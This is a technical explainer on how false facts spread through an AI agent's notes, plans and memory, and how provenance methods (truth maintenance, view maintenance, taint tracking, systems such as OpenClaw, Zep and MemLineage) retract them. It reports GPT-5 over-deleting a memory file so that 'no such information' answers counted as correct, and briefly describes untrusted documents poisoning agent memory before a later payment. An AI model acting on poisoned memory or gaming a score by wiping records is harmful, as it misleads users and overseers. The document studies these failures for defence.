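# Tracing and retracting false facts in the context and memory of AI agents

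## How one false fact spreads through an agent's notes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, searching the web and running code, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The agent keeps written records as it works, and a false statement that enters them from a web page or document usually spreads. The agent writes a note from the statement, uses the note to make a plan, and later mentions the plan in a summary. Deleting the web page at that point does very little, because the note, plan and summary remain.

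Retracting a false statement means withdrawing it and any statements that are unsupported without it, while keeping the rest. This usually requires provenance (also called lineage), a record of the sources and earlier entries that went into each thing the agent wrote. Researchers have taken four approaches. The software around the model can log everything the model had read when it wrote an entry. The model can state what it relied on as it writes. A later analysis can infer from the finished text what influenced it. Or the system can skip most of the tracing and check whether a memory still holds when the agent reads it.

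### Context and memory

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each call must include a block of text, the context, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, the model's earlier reasoning and the output of its tools. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a file reader or a web search. The context has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's recall gets worse as the context fills up. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a developers' guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three remedies. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary written by the model. Tool-result clearing replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder. Memory consists of notes that the agent writes to files outside the context, so that they outlast the session. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude checks a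 memory directory before it starts a task, and it can create, update and delete files there.

The guide's worked example is an agent that compares model organisms for research on ageing. It reads eight review articles of about 40,000 tokens each in two batches, writes a note after each batch, and then writes a synthesis. A new session starts with whatever the agent saved to memory, but without the articles. If the agent concluded in the first session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, it should build on that in the second without working it out again. Memory is meant to allow this reuse, which is also why a mistake in a note can persist long after the page it came from has left the agent's context.

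A source is an item from outside the agent's reasoning, such as a tool result, a document or a message from the user. A derived entry is something the agent produced from sources or earlier entries, such as a note, plan, summary, cached output or skill (a stored procedure the agent can run again).

Ordinary context management already deletes sources and keeps the entries derived from them. According to *Context editing*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, clearing removes the oldest tool results first and by default removes nothing else, so the agent's reasoning stays. If a cleared result contained an error, the conclusion the model drew from it is still in the context, but nothing there shows where it came from. Clearing still seems a good way to save space. According to He, it is among the safest and lightest, since the agent can always fetch a file again. Compaction makes an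 error's source even harder to trace, because it merges user messages, tool results and earlier summaries into one new text.

### One wrong web page

Suppose a developer asks an agent whether to move a company's production servers to version 3 of a software library. The agent opens a config file, source C, which sets production to Python 3.8, and records this in note 1. It then finds a false statement on a web page, source A, that version 3 runs on Python 3.8, and copies it into note 2. Next it opens the library's changelog, source B, and writes note 3 on the licence, which appears in both A and B, and note 4 on a speed gain, which appears only in B. It uses notes 1 and 2 to make a plan to upgrade. Finally, it writes a three-sentence summary.

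| Entry | Content | What it rests on | After the withdrawal of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | Production runs Python 3.8 | C | stays |
| Note 2 | Version 3 runs on Python 3.8 | A | goes |
| Note 3 | The library's licence | A alone, or B alone | stays |
| Note 4 | Version 3 is faster | B | stays |
| Plan | Upgrade production to version 3 | notes 1 and 2 together | goes |
| Summary, sentence 1 | The plan | the plan | goes |
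| Summary, sentence 2 | The licence | note 3 | stays |
| Summary, sentence 3 | The speed gain | note 4 | stays |

An influence edge is a recorded link showing that the agent used one entry to produce another. If the agent took the licence from both pages, following the edges outward from A leads to note 2, note 3, the plan and the summary. That is too many entries, because the edges show that the agent used A to write note 3 but not that note 3 would still be supported without A.

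A support set is a group of sources that together suffice for an entry, and an entry may have several. Note 3 has two, {A} and {B}. The plan has only one, {A, C}, because it needs both the compatibility claim and the Python version. An entry stands as long as at least one of its support sets is complete. Truth maintenance systems, from an older branch of AI, already applied exactly this rule. If A is retracted, note 3 still has {B}, but the plan loses its only support set.

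Text in an agent's context can influence a note without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, notes that "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". The false web page was in the context when the agent wrote note 4 and may have affected its wording, but it has no bearing on whether note 4 is true.

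A retraction can go wrong in two ways. A leak is an entry that stays in use after its support is gone. If the developer deletes the web page and note 2 but leaves the plan and the first sentence of the summary, both are leaks. The sentence may well be the more harmful leak, since a later session might read only the summary. Over-deletion is the removal of an entry that still has other support. Rolling the session back to before the agent opened the web page leaves no leaks, but it also removes notes 3 and 4 and two good sentences of the summary. Deleting the whole summary loses the same two sentences.

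Withdrawing A leaves open whether version 3 works on Python 3.8, since the withdrawal is not evidence that version 3 fails there. The agent should treat the question as unanswered and check.

### The MEME benchmark

Leaks are common in practice. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMOREPAIR* that six memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries in use after a deletion, a correction or a change of interface. *MEME*, a benchmark by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (May 2026), examines the reasons more closely. It contains 100 simulated histories, or episodes, of about 35,000 tokens each, half about a person's daily life and half about a software project. The user mentions facts over several sessions, between long stretches of unrelated conversation, and then one of the facts changes. Most values have invented names so that a model cannot answer from its training. The facts are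 linked in a dependency graph, which Jung and colleagues wrote by hand and which determines the correct answer after a change.

Four of the six tasks test single facts or collections of facts: repeating a fact word for word (Exact Recall), combining several facts (Aggregation), listing a fact's past values (Tracking), and no longer reporting a fact that the user asked to remove (Deletion). The other two, Cascade and Absence, test dependencies. In Cascade, the user has stated a rule, for instance that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a particular drug. When the user later reports the diagnosis, the system should name the new drug. In Absence, the user has said that one fact depends on another, as a commute depends on a home address, but has given no rule for how the dependent fact changes. After the user moves, the correct answer is that the commute is uncertain.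 The upgrade plan is in almost the same position once the web page is gone.

A system that never stored the commute could still pass Absence, so Jung and colleagues gave credit on Cascade, Absence and Deletion only when the system had also answered correctly before the change.

The six memory systems tested all used the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Two search through raw pieces of the conversation, one by keyword and one by similarity of meaning. Mem0 and Graphiti have a model extract facts before storing them. The last two let a model keep text files, one as a small wiki and the other, MD-flat, as a single markdown file. On average, the six scored 62% on Exact Recall, 3% on Cascade and 1% on Absence. Models could do many of the Cascade and Absence tasks when given only the relevant facts. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 74% on Cascade and 37% on Absence, and Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger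 model, scored 93% and 72%.

Most of the systems had stored both the dependency and the change. In one episode that Jung and colleagues traced step by step, Graphiti had stored the change in its graph, but its search ranked the change too low to return it. Mem0 returned the change, but the answering model still gave the old value.

Several obvious repairs failed:

- An automatic prompt optimiser added explicit advice about dependencies to the prompts of three systems. MD-flat's overall score rose from 27% to 52%, and none of the gain came from Cascade or Absence.
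- Retrieving up to 40 items per question left Cascade at 2% or below. Absence rose to at most 25%, for keyword search.
- A stronger answering model, Claude Sonnet 4, moved average Cascade from 3% to 2%.
- Removing all the unrelated conversation made hardly any difference.

When the prompt told the model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed, and then answer, similarity search's scores rose to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence, but its Exact Recall score fell from 95% to 55%. Jung and colleagues regard this prompt as a diagnostic because it tells the model the procedure being tested.

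One configuration partly closed the gap. With Opus 4.7 managing MD-flat's file, scores on a subset of 20 episodes reached 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence, at about 70 times the cost ($4.54 per episode against 6.5 cents). A repeat with three random seeds and a newer answering model gave 38% and 40%. Opus wrote each dependency on its own line under the label "Contingency", for example that the exercise routine becomes yoga twice a week if the health condition changes. When the change arrived, it used those lines to fill in the new values. Where no rule existed, it removed the dependent facts and left a reminder to ask the user. This amounts to recording provenance by hand and using it to retract facts. The same model did not help Mem0 or Graphiti, which break text into small facts and lose the contingency wording in the process. The rewriting also lowered MD-flat's scores on Exact Recall,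 from 95% to 60%, and Tracking, from 70% to 20%.

GPT-5 in the same role scored 30% on Absence, partly by deleting too much rather than retracting the false fact. In one episode it replaced all 32 entries in the file with four new ones. When asked about the commute, the system answered that it had no such information, which counted as correct. The over-deletion also shows in GPT-5's Exact Recall, which was 25%.

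Newer memory systems do little better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, reran MEME in October 2026 on seven memory systems, several of them more recent, and got between 1% and 9% on Cascade. These figures are not exactly comparable with the original ones, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the questions instead of GPT-4.1-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 48% on Cascade with the full history in its context and 82% with just the relevant evidence, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, reached only 2% even with just the relevant evidence. So a capable model can often work out the consequences when it has the relevant evidence, but the memory systems mostly fail to provide it.

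MEME probably understates the difficulty of the library case. Its users state their dependencies ("if I move, this would change"), but in the library case nobody tells the agent that the upgrade plan depends on note 2. That link exists only in the model's reasoning. When Jung and colleagues removed the stated dependencies, the memory systems already scored too low to drop further, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the relevant facts, dropped from 59% to 19% on Absence.

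### Agents that copy their own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) found that old entries have a large effect on new work, which makes leaks matter more. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. The paper calls this tendency experience-following.

In a 2025 preprint, Xiong and colleagues tested one agent that answered questions about health records, one that planned paths for a self-driving car and one that classified network attacks. For each new task, the agent retrieved similar past tasks and its own outputs on them to use as examples. On health records and driving, the agents scored lower when they stored every new output (13.0% and 32.5%) than when they stored none (16.9% and 40.5%). On network attacks, there was almost no difference. When the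 agents stored only outputs that matched the known right answer, they scored 38.9% on health records and 50.9% on driving.

A second run of the driving agent isolated the effect of stored errors by using the same retrieved examples with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The error-free version did better from the start, and when the agent stored everything, the gap widened during the run. The agent retrieves a flawed example, imitates it and stores the imitation, which it retrieves in a later task. In the same way, an agent could copy a stored record of the library upgrade when it does the next upgrade, long after someone had deleted the web page.

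Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that repeatedly proved unhelpful. With a checker that had the right answers, accuracy on health records rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. With a language model as the checker, the same policy lowered the network-attack agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. They attribute such losses to the judge sometimes removing good examples. Even with a perfect checker, the policy evaluates each record only by its own results. Deleting a bad record therefore doesn't remove the records the agent made from it, and each of those stays in use until it has failed often enough itself.

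## How older systems retract a fact exactly

Decades before language models existed, computer programs could retract a fact and exactly the conclusions that depended on it. AI researchers built the first such systems in the 1970s, for programs that reasoned from explicit rules. Database researchers later developed much the same bookkeeping for stored query results, and security researchers had a cruder version for tracking secrets through a program. Methods for agent memory reuse parts of all three, but mostly without the conditions that made retraction exact.

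### Truth maintenance systems

A truth maintenance system runs alongside an inference program and records the reasons for each of the program's beliefs. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that attaches to each belief a justification, a record of the other beliefs it came from. When one belief changes, the system recomputes the status of every belief that depends on it.

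*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a justification in Doyle's design as two lists of beliefs, an inlist and an outlist. A justification is valid when every belief on its inlist is IN and every belief on its outlist is OUT. A belief is IN if it has at least one valid justification, and OUT otherwise.

In the library example, the plan has a single justification with notes 1 and 2 on its inlist. Note 3 has two justifications, one from the web page (A) and one from the changelog (B). When the developer withdraws A, the change spreads as follows:

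1. A goes OUT.
2. Note 2 goes OUT, since its only justification needs A.
3. Note 3 loses its justification from A, but the one from B is still valid, so it stays IN. Nothing that rests on note 3 needs checking.
4. The plan goes OUT, since its only justification needs note 2.
5. The first sentence of the summary goes OUT with the plan. The other two sentences rest on notes 3 and 4 and stay IN.

The system keeps the OUT entries. If the developer finds that the web page was right after all, A comes back IN, and the system uses the recorded justifications to restore note 2, the plan and the sentence without any new reasoning.

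OUT means only that the record contains no valid reason for a belief. De Kleer warns against confusing this with belief in the opposite. This difference is useful in an outlist. Suppose the agent keeps a reminder to check whether version 3 runs on Python 3.8, and the reminder's justification has note 2 on its outlist. The reminder is OUT while note 2 is IN and seems to answer the question. When note 2 goes OUT, the reminder comes IN, so withdrawing the web page automatically reopens the question.

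The system never analyzes what a belief means. Ingargiola's lecture notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* point out that it treats a sentence and its negation as unrelated until someone adds a justification that connects them. Likewise, it would not detect that a line in the summary restates note 2, so the inferring program has to report that link.

### Labels that list every support set

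Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. To see what would follow from withdrawing the config file (C) instead of the web page, the developer would have to change the statuses and let the system work through the network again. De Kleer found this too restrictive for his work, which included finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to compare several incompatible guesses about which component is broken.

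His solution was to store a label with each belief, listing the minimal sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. He called these sets environments, which is another name for support sets. The program supplies only the justifications, and the system computes the labels. For each justification, it takes one support set from each belief on the inlist and merges them. It then pools the results from all the justifications and discards any set that contains a smaller one or is known to be contradictory.

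| Entry | Comes from | Label | Holds with only B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | C | {C} | yes |
| Note 2 | A | {A} | no |
| Note 3 | A, or B | {A} or {B} | yes |
| Note 4 | B | {B} | yes |
| Plan | notes 1 and 2 | {A, C} | no |
| Whole summary | plan, note 3 and note 4 | {A, B, C} | no |

The plan contributes {A, C} to the summary's label, and note 4 contributes {B}. Note 3 contributes either {A} or {B}, but both are already present, so either choice gives {A, B, C}. If the agent stores the summary as one block of text, the whole summary therefore fails when A is retracted. If it stores the three sentences separately, the second sentence has note 3's label and the third has note 4's, so both remain valid.

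Once entries have labels, retraction only requires comparing each entry's support sets with the sources the developer still accepts. The developer doesn't have to delete anything or recompute the network, and can check the effect of withdrawing C, or A and C together, just as easily.

De Kleer required a label to be sound (every set in it suffices) and complete (it includes every minimal set that suffices). An incomplete label can cause over-deletion. If note 3's label lacked {B}, for example, the system would drop note 3 when it retracted A. An unsound label can cause a leak, because if the plan's label wrongly listed {C} alone, the system would keep the plan after retracting A.

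The drawback is that n assumptions can produce up to 2ⁿ sets, which is over a trillion for 40 sources. An ordinary agent session would probably produce far fewer, because most notes have only one or two alternative supports. De Kleer also cautions that his system suits tasks that require all the solutions, while older designs suit the search for a single one. Doyle's statuses could be enough for an agent that only needs its current memory to be right.

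Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, built a modern version, the Transactional Research Ledger, which stores support sets for the claims of AI research agents. They compared it with a Doyle-style and a de Kleer-style system on 3,600 artificial revisions. Both older designs identified exactly the affected items every time, and the new ledger did so in 3,551 cases. They say this shows that implementations of the same rules agree, but is not evidence about real research. In a separate artificial test, flagging everything reachable from a withdrawn item caught every claim that had lost its support, but also flagged 30.3% of the sound claims that still had another support set.

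### Counting derivations and deleting too much

Databases face the same problem when they store the result of a query. A view is a table computed from other tables, and a materialized view is one that the database keeps on disk to avoid recomputing it. Gupta and Mumick, in *Materialized Views*, compare it to a cache, which becomes out of date when the underlying data changes. Recomputing the whole view is usually wasteful, since a small change in the data tends to affect only a small part of the result.

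Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, gave two algorithms for updating only that part. The counting algorithm stores the number of ways the database can derive each row of the view. Note 3 would have a count of two. Withdrawing A lowers that count to one, so the note stays. Note 2's count falls from one to zero, so the algorithm deletes the note. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Incremental View Maintenance* page gives the same rule for duplicate rows that a view shows only once. The database may delete such a row only when its count reaches zero.

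Counting takes less storage than labels because it keeps a number instead of a list of sets. But the developer can't tell from a count which source supports the entry, even when the count is one.

The other algorithm, delete-and-rederive (DRed), first removes too much and then puts some of it back. In the library example:

1. Following the links from A, it deletes notes 2 and 3, the plan and the first two sentences of the summary.
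2. It then looks for deleted entries that still follow from what remains. Note 3 follows from B, so it returns.
3. With note 3 back, the second sentence returns too. Note 2, the plan and the first sentence have nothing left to follow from and stay deleted.

DRed doesn't need stored support sets or counts, only links to follow and a way to produce an entry again. A database can do this by running part of a query. An agent would have to call the model again without the web page, which takes more computation and, as explained below, may not return the same note.

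### One formula for all of these

Database researchers also asked how to describe the origin of a result in general. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan introduced why-provenance in 2001. It explains a row in a query result by its witnesses, which are sets of source rows that suffice to produce it. A minimal witness is again a support set. Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen showed in 2007 that a single polynomial can carry this information and more. Addition stands for alternatives and multiplication for joint use:

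- note 3 = A + B
- plan = A·C
- summary = (A·C)·(A + B)·B = A²BC + AB²C

The mathematical structure behind this is a semiring, roughly a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the familiar rules. The same polynomial gives different information depending on the values put into it. Setting every source to 1 gives note 3 the value 2, its count in the counting algorithm. With true or false for each source, "or" for addition and "and" for multiplication, the polynomial is true if the entry survives and false if it doesn't. Setting A to false leaves note 3 equal to B, and makes the plan and the summary false. If repetition and redundant terms don't matter, the summary's polynomial shrinks to ABC, which is de Kleer's label. Kumar and colleagues also equate support sets, de Kleer's labels and this true-or-false form of the polynomial.

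Cycles need more care. Suppose in a later session the agent reads in its own summary that production will move to version 3, concludes that version 3 must run on Python 3.8, and adds this conclusion to note 2 as confirmation. Note 2 now supports the plan, the plan supports the summary's first sentence, and that sentence supports note 2. If n stands for note 2, its equation becomes n = A + C·n.

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives the infinite sum A + AC + AC² + .... Every term contains A, so note 2 should be false once A is. But a program that sets A to false in the original equation gets n = C·n. Since C is true, both n = true and n = false solve this, and choosing n = true keeps three entries that support only each other. The correct choice is the least solution, n = false, because it makes an entry in the loop true only if something outside the loop supports it.

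Doyle's system rejects circular support outright. In de Kleer's, the loop adds the set {A, C} to note 2, but the system discards it because note 2 already has {A}. Plain counting fails because the loop has raised note 2's count to two, and withdrawing A only lowers it to one. DRed, which Gupta and colleagues proposed for views that refer to themselves, works because it deletes the whole loop before looking for surviving support. Agents that build on their own records could easily create such loops, so a memory system that only counts a note's supports will probably keep some false notes.

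All of this assumes that the developer knows A is false. Often she may know only that the plan is wrong and want to find the smallest change to the sources that removes it. Any such change has to break every support set of the plan. Removing either A or C is enough here, but the problem becomes very hard with many overlapping support sets. Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved in 2002 that, for general queries, it is NP-hard to find the deletion that removes the fewest sources or the one that does the least damage to other results. This means that no known method avoids a steep growth in running time in the worst case. A minimal deletion can also remove a correct source. In this example, removing the config file, which is correct, would remove the plan just as removing the web page would.

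### Taint tracking

Taint tracking comes from computer security, where people worried that programs might leak secrets. Dorothy Denning gave it a general form in 1976. Each piece of data carries a security class, and anything a program computes from several pieces gets a class at least as strict as each of theirs. For retraction, the class can be a taint label such as "depends on A".

Denning distinguished explicit from implicit flows. In an explicit flow, the program copies the secret or computes a value from it, as in "set y to x", where x is the secret. The agent created an explicit flow when it copied the compatibility claim into note 2. In an implicit flow, the secret affects which steps the program runs. For example, a program might set y to 0 and then, if x is 1, set y to 1. Anyone who sees y then knows whether x is 1, even though the program never copied x.

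This remains true when x is 0 and the program skips the second step. A tracker that marks data only when an instruction writes to it will miss that case. Dorothy and Peter Denning therefore proposed in 1977 to check a program's text before running it, since the text shows both branches. An agent has no such text to check. If it stopped looking for the official compatibility table because the web page seemed to answer the question, the missing search is a consequence of A, but there is no entry to mark.

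Implicit flows also spread taint very widely. Suppose the agent opened the changelog only because the web page made version 3 look feasible. Under Denning's rule, everything the agent took from the changelog depends on A, including note 4 on the speed gain, which is true regardless of what is on the web page.

Even without implicit flows, note 3 gets the same taint label as the plan, because taint labels, like influence edges, ignore alternative support. This is sensible for secrets, where any influence may reveal something. For retraction, it avoids leaks but causes a lot of over-deletion. Researchers who adapt taint tracking to language models must also determine which inputs actually affected an output.

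### Why a language model breaks the assumptions

To retract a fact exactly, the system that produces the entries has to record the true antecedents of each one. For delete-and-rederive, it also has to give the same output when it runs again on the same input. A database meets both requirements, because it computes each result by combining specific rows, which it can record, and the same query on the same rows returns the same answer.

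In de Kleer's architecture, the program must report every inference to the truth maintenance system. He traced difficulties to programs that made decisions based on the system's record without reporting them. A language model would constantly break this rule, because it produces each word from its whole context and what it learned in training, and it returns no list of the passages it used. Software can prompt the model to write its own label, called a receipt, when it writes a note. But the model generates the receipt like any other text, so the receipt may omit a source or include one the model did not use.

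Small gaps in the record do disproportionate damage. When Kumar and colleagues randomly removed 5% of the true links from their artificial records, 17.2% of the statements that should have been retracted stayed in use. One missing link can be enough to keep a false entry in use, because a plan whose link to note 2 is missing appears to rest on note 1 alone. The ledger also gives no warning of these failures: in another test, it reported no leaks at any rate of missing links, although the true share of leaks equalled the share of unregistered links. Kumar and colleagues say that the ledger relies on someone else to supply the dependencies and cannot infer a missing one.

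Rerunning a model also differs from rerunning a query because models usually pick each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a different plan on the next call. If the plan changes after the developer removes the web page, the page may have mattered, or the change may be random. If the plan stays the same, the model may have found the compatibility claim plausible from its training, which no log of the context contains. A database can immediately check whether a rederived row matches the old one, but an agent has to judge whether two differently worded notes make the same claim.

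### Should a belief go when its reasons go?

Even a perfect record doesn't settle whether an agent should drop a belief once its reasons are gone, which philosophers and logicians have argued over since the 1980s. On the foundations view, which truth maintenance systems follow, a belief needs a reason, so the agent should drop it. This view distinguishes what Johnson and Shapiro, in *Dependency-Directed Reconsideration*, call base beliefs, which have independent standing, from derived beliefs, which don't. On the coherence view, an agent may keep a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, and needs a reason only to change it.

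The best-known argument for coherence is in Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986). Harman pointed out that people rarely remember why they believe things, so they would have to give up nearly everything they know if they dropped every belief they could no longer give reasons for. In his example, a student named Karen takes an aptitude test that shows a talent for music and none for history. She had done well in history, so she decides that the course must have been easy, and plans to take more music. Some days later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. Harman thought it reasonable for her to keep these conclusions if she no longer remembers that they came from the test. But he also held that she should give up a belief if she believes that her reasons for it were bad.

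Karen's music course closely resembles the upgrade plan. Nothing contradicts the plan after the web page is removed, so an agent that waits for a contradiction before dropping the plan will carry it out. This leak makes pure coherence a poor rule for retraction. Harman's argument from memory is also weaker for an agent, because software can keep reasons that a person would forget.

It still has some force where the record has gaps. If the agent never recorded that the changelog supports note 3, the foundations rule deletes a true note. The rule also deletes a note that the agent has relied on in fifty successful deployments if the agent didn't record them as evidence. A strict foundations rule therefore deletes too much when links to good support are missing, while a coherence rule can keep conclusions drawn from the false fact whether or not the links are there. A reasonable compromise,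 close to Harman's own, is to remove an entry when the record shows that it depended on the false fact and shows no other support, and to keep an entry that merely lacks a recorded reason.

The leading formal theory of belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It is closer to the coherence side, because in its original form it treats all beliefs alike and keeps no record of which came from which. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists its three operations: adding a belief (expansion), removing one (contraction), and adding one while removing whatever conflicts with it (revision). AGM also sets conditions, called postulates, that a rational change should meet. For example, a revision should end with the new belief accepted, and a change should remove no more than it has to. Almeida and Casals note that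 exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, and that it needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, which the theory gives little help in finding.

The order in which facts arrive can also leave an agent without a correct belief, even after the false one is retracted. Suppose the agent once had a correct note that version 3 needs Python 3.10, and discarded it because the web page seemed more reliable. Withdrawing the page removes note 2 but doesn't by itself restore the discarded note. Johnson and Shapiro call the missing step reconsideration. Their system keeps the beliefs it removes and, after a retraction, re-examines those whose removal depended on the retracted belief. An agent that overwrites its memory file can't do this because it no longer has the discarded notes.

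At least one agent memory system, Kumiho, builds directly on AGM. Park (2026) developed it and describes it in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*. Kumiho stores memories as nodes in a graph and keeps the old version when a new one supersedes it. "Depends on" links connect a conclusion to what it rests on, and a function called AnalyzeImpact follows these links to find conclusions that may need review. Park proves that the system meets the basic AGM postulates for revision, within a deliberately simple logic of single facts. Park rejects Recovery, the postulate that removing a belief and then adding it back must restore everything the removal took away.

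Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated tests of the postulates, which suggests that the code implements the theory correctly. The tests don't establish that an agent will record the right "depends on" links when it writes a plan.

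## Recording in code everything the model had read

The program that runs an agent assembles the context for every model call, so it can log the provenance of each entry the model writes without querying the model. It records every source and earlier entry in the context as a parent of the new entry, because the model could have read any of them.

The best argument for this approach is that rewording can't remove the label. If the agent had translated the compatibility claim when writing note 2, or shortened it to "3.8 is fine", a search for the web page's wording would have missed the note. The program's record would still have listed the web page (A), because the record depends on what the call contained and not on what the model wrote. This holds after ten rounds of summarizing, as long as the program records the parents each time.

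A full log also tends to cause over-deletion rather than leaks, because it lists parents that made no difference but omits nothing that was in the context. That is the safer error if leaks are the main worry, since even a few missing links can keep many false entries in use. Logging also adds little time. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) measured about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry with its parents and a digital signature, while a typical model call takes between a tenth of a second and a second.

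### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, applies this principle to whole sessions. A background process called dreaming picks out statements worth keeping from past conversations and merges them with older ones in a memory file. After one round of merging, the memory text did not reliably show which conversations its statements came from. This was a problem for companies that wanted to erase everything the agent had learned from a source such as a former employee or an email account.

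OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on 25 August, addresses this with the rule that "the model never carries provenance". It works as follows:

1. When the pipeline creates an entry, code stores the sessions it came from in a database, separately from the text.
2. When the model merges several entries, code gives the result the union of their sessions.
3. When an operator tells the system to forget a session, code deletes every entry that has this session among its origins, even if the entry has other origins too. No model tries to rewrite the entry without the unwanted part.
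4. Code then sweeps the search indexes, the short-term memory and the backups that dreaming keeps. In the plan's words, "A deletion that survives in a backup namespace is not a deletion."
5. Code also records the session as forgotten, and later ingestion and indexing skip it.

The fifth step is necessary because OpenClaw keeps the original transcripts, and the deletion clears its record of which text it has already processed. Without the forgotten-session record, OpenClaw would treat the old conversation as new in the next round of dreaming and learn the same facts again.

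The product documentation, OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, describes all five steps as working features. It adds that indexing checks the forgotten sessions again just before publishing, so a job that began before the deletion can't bring the text back. The plan also describes a live test with made-up sessions, but gives no results.

According to the plan, when an entry has several origins, the operator can rerun dreaming to regenerate whatever the remaining sessions still support. The documentation says only that those sessions may support a new entry later. OpenClaw can therefore delete entries, as delete-and-rederive requires, but can't be relied on to rederive what is still supported.

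An operator also cannot select single facts to delete, only whole sessions, so withdrawing the web page in the library example would mean forgetting the entire session. If the pipeline had tracked all six entries, it would delete all six, including note 1, which the agent wrote before it opened the page.

If the agent had instead written its notes directly into a memory file, OpenClaw would have no record of where they came from. It would delete lines that exactly quote the forgotten session and list the file for a person to review. It would not remove untracked paraphrases, entries from before tracking began, backups stored elsewhere or the memories of other agents. So the label still identifies the origin of a reworded entry only when the entry passes through the code that attaches the label.

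The plan also relies on the model for one part of the record. After a merge, the model lists the earlier entries that went into the result, and OpenClaw takes the union of those entries' sessions. If the model used an entry but didn't list it, the result would presumably lack that entry's sessions. Recording every entry the model read as a parent of the result would prevent this, but it would also mean deleting more.

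### Zep and Graphiti

Zep is a commercial memory service built on Graphiti, an open-source graph system and one of the six systems in MEME. Both store each message, document chunk or data record word for word as an "episode". A model extracts people and things from the episodes as nodes, and facts as edges between the nodes. As the software builds the graph, it records a list of episodes on each edge. When "J. Smith" and "John Smith" turn out to be the same person, the merged node keeps the episodes of both.

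Zep's founder, Daniel Chalef, argues for building this record into the data structure instead of reconstructing it from logs. In his talk *Citation Needed* (Chalef, 2026), he also warned that provenance is hard to maintain when an agent keeps its memory in text files, because it is hard to tell afterwards which sources justified a changed line. This creates a trade-off, since the best results on MEME came from a text file.

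In Zep (2026), deleting an episode removes a fact from the graph only if no remaining episode supports it. In one example, a health record, a lab report and an intake chat all support the fact that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Deleting the chat leaves the allergy in the graph but removes the patient's preference for contact by chat, which had no other source.

OpenClaw and Zep thus store the same kind of list but apply opposite rules to it. OpenClaw deletes an entry when any of its sources is removed, as if the entry needed all of them. Zep keeps a fact as long as one source remains, as if each were enough by itself. Both the web page and the changelog (B) state the licence in note 3, so Zep's rule is right for that note and OpenClaw's deletes a true one. The upgrade plan needs both the web page and the config file (C), so OpenClaw's rule is right there, while Zep's would keep the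 plan because the config file remains.

Unlike a plain list of sources, support sets can distinguish these cases. Zep's rule seems reasonable for facts that several conversations state outright, which are mostly what a system like Graphiti extracts. It is riskier for conclusions that combine sources.

Graphiti also records only part of what the model had read. Its extraction step gives the model earlier episodes as background for the new one, according to a March 2026 copy of its source code on the software directory Glama. But according to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, a fact's episode list contains only the episode that first yielded the fact and later ones that repeat or contradict it. The list may therefore omit an earlier message that the model needed to understand the new one.

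Suppose the graph held the correct fact that version 3 needs Python 3.10, and Zep marked it as no longer valid because the false web page contradicted it. Deleting the page would not restore the fact. Zep's current documentation, *Deleting Data from the Graph*, states that a fact stays invalidated after the episode that invalidated it is gone, so Zep lacks the reconsideration step that Johnson and Shapiro described. Zep also doesn't rewrite the summaries of nodes that other episodes share, so the false claim could survive there.

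The effect of a deletion has also depended on the version and the interface. An older edition of Zep's documentation says that deleting an episode removes every fact linked to it. In the March 2026 copy of Graphiti, the deletion function removes a fact if the deleted episode comes first in the fact's list of episodes, regardless of what else supports it. Another code excerpt on Glama shows that Graphiti's web server deletes only the episode itself. mdproctor, a developer who had relied on that server, found the derived facts still in the graph and stopped offering the feature (*Erasing what was extracted*).

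| After deletion of the web page | Claim in note 2 (page only) | Claim in note 3 (page, then changelog) |
|---|---|---|
| Zep, current documentation | removed | kept |
| Zep, older documentation | removed | removed |
| Graphiti library, March 2026 copy | removed | removed |
| Graphiti web server | kept | kept |

Only the behaviour described in Zep's current documentation is correct for both notes. Anyone who relies on one of these systems to retract facts should probably test it with a fact that has two sources.

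### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage for security. An agent may summarize an untrusted document, save the summary and act on it weeks later, for example by making a payment. A digital signature shows only that the agent wrote the summary, so MemLineage also records what each memory came from.

Its derivation graph has a link from an item p to an entry c if p was in the model's context when the model wrote c. Each link has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much p influenced c. Each item also has a trust level, where 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted items, 2 derived from untrusted items and 3 external. Higher numbers are less safe. A new entry gets its level from this rule:

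trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

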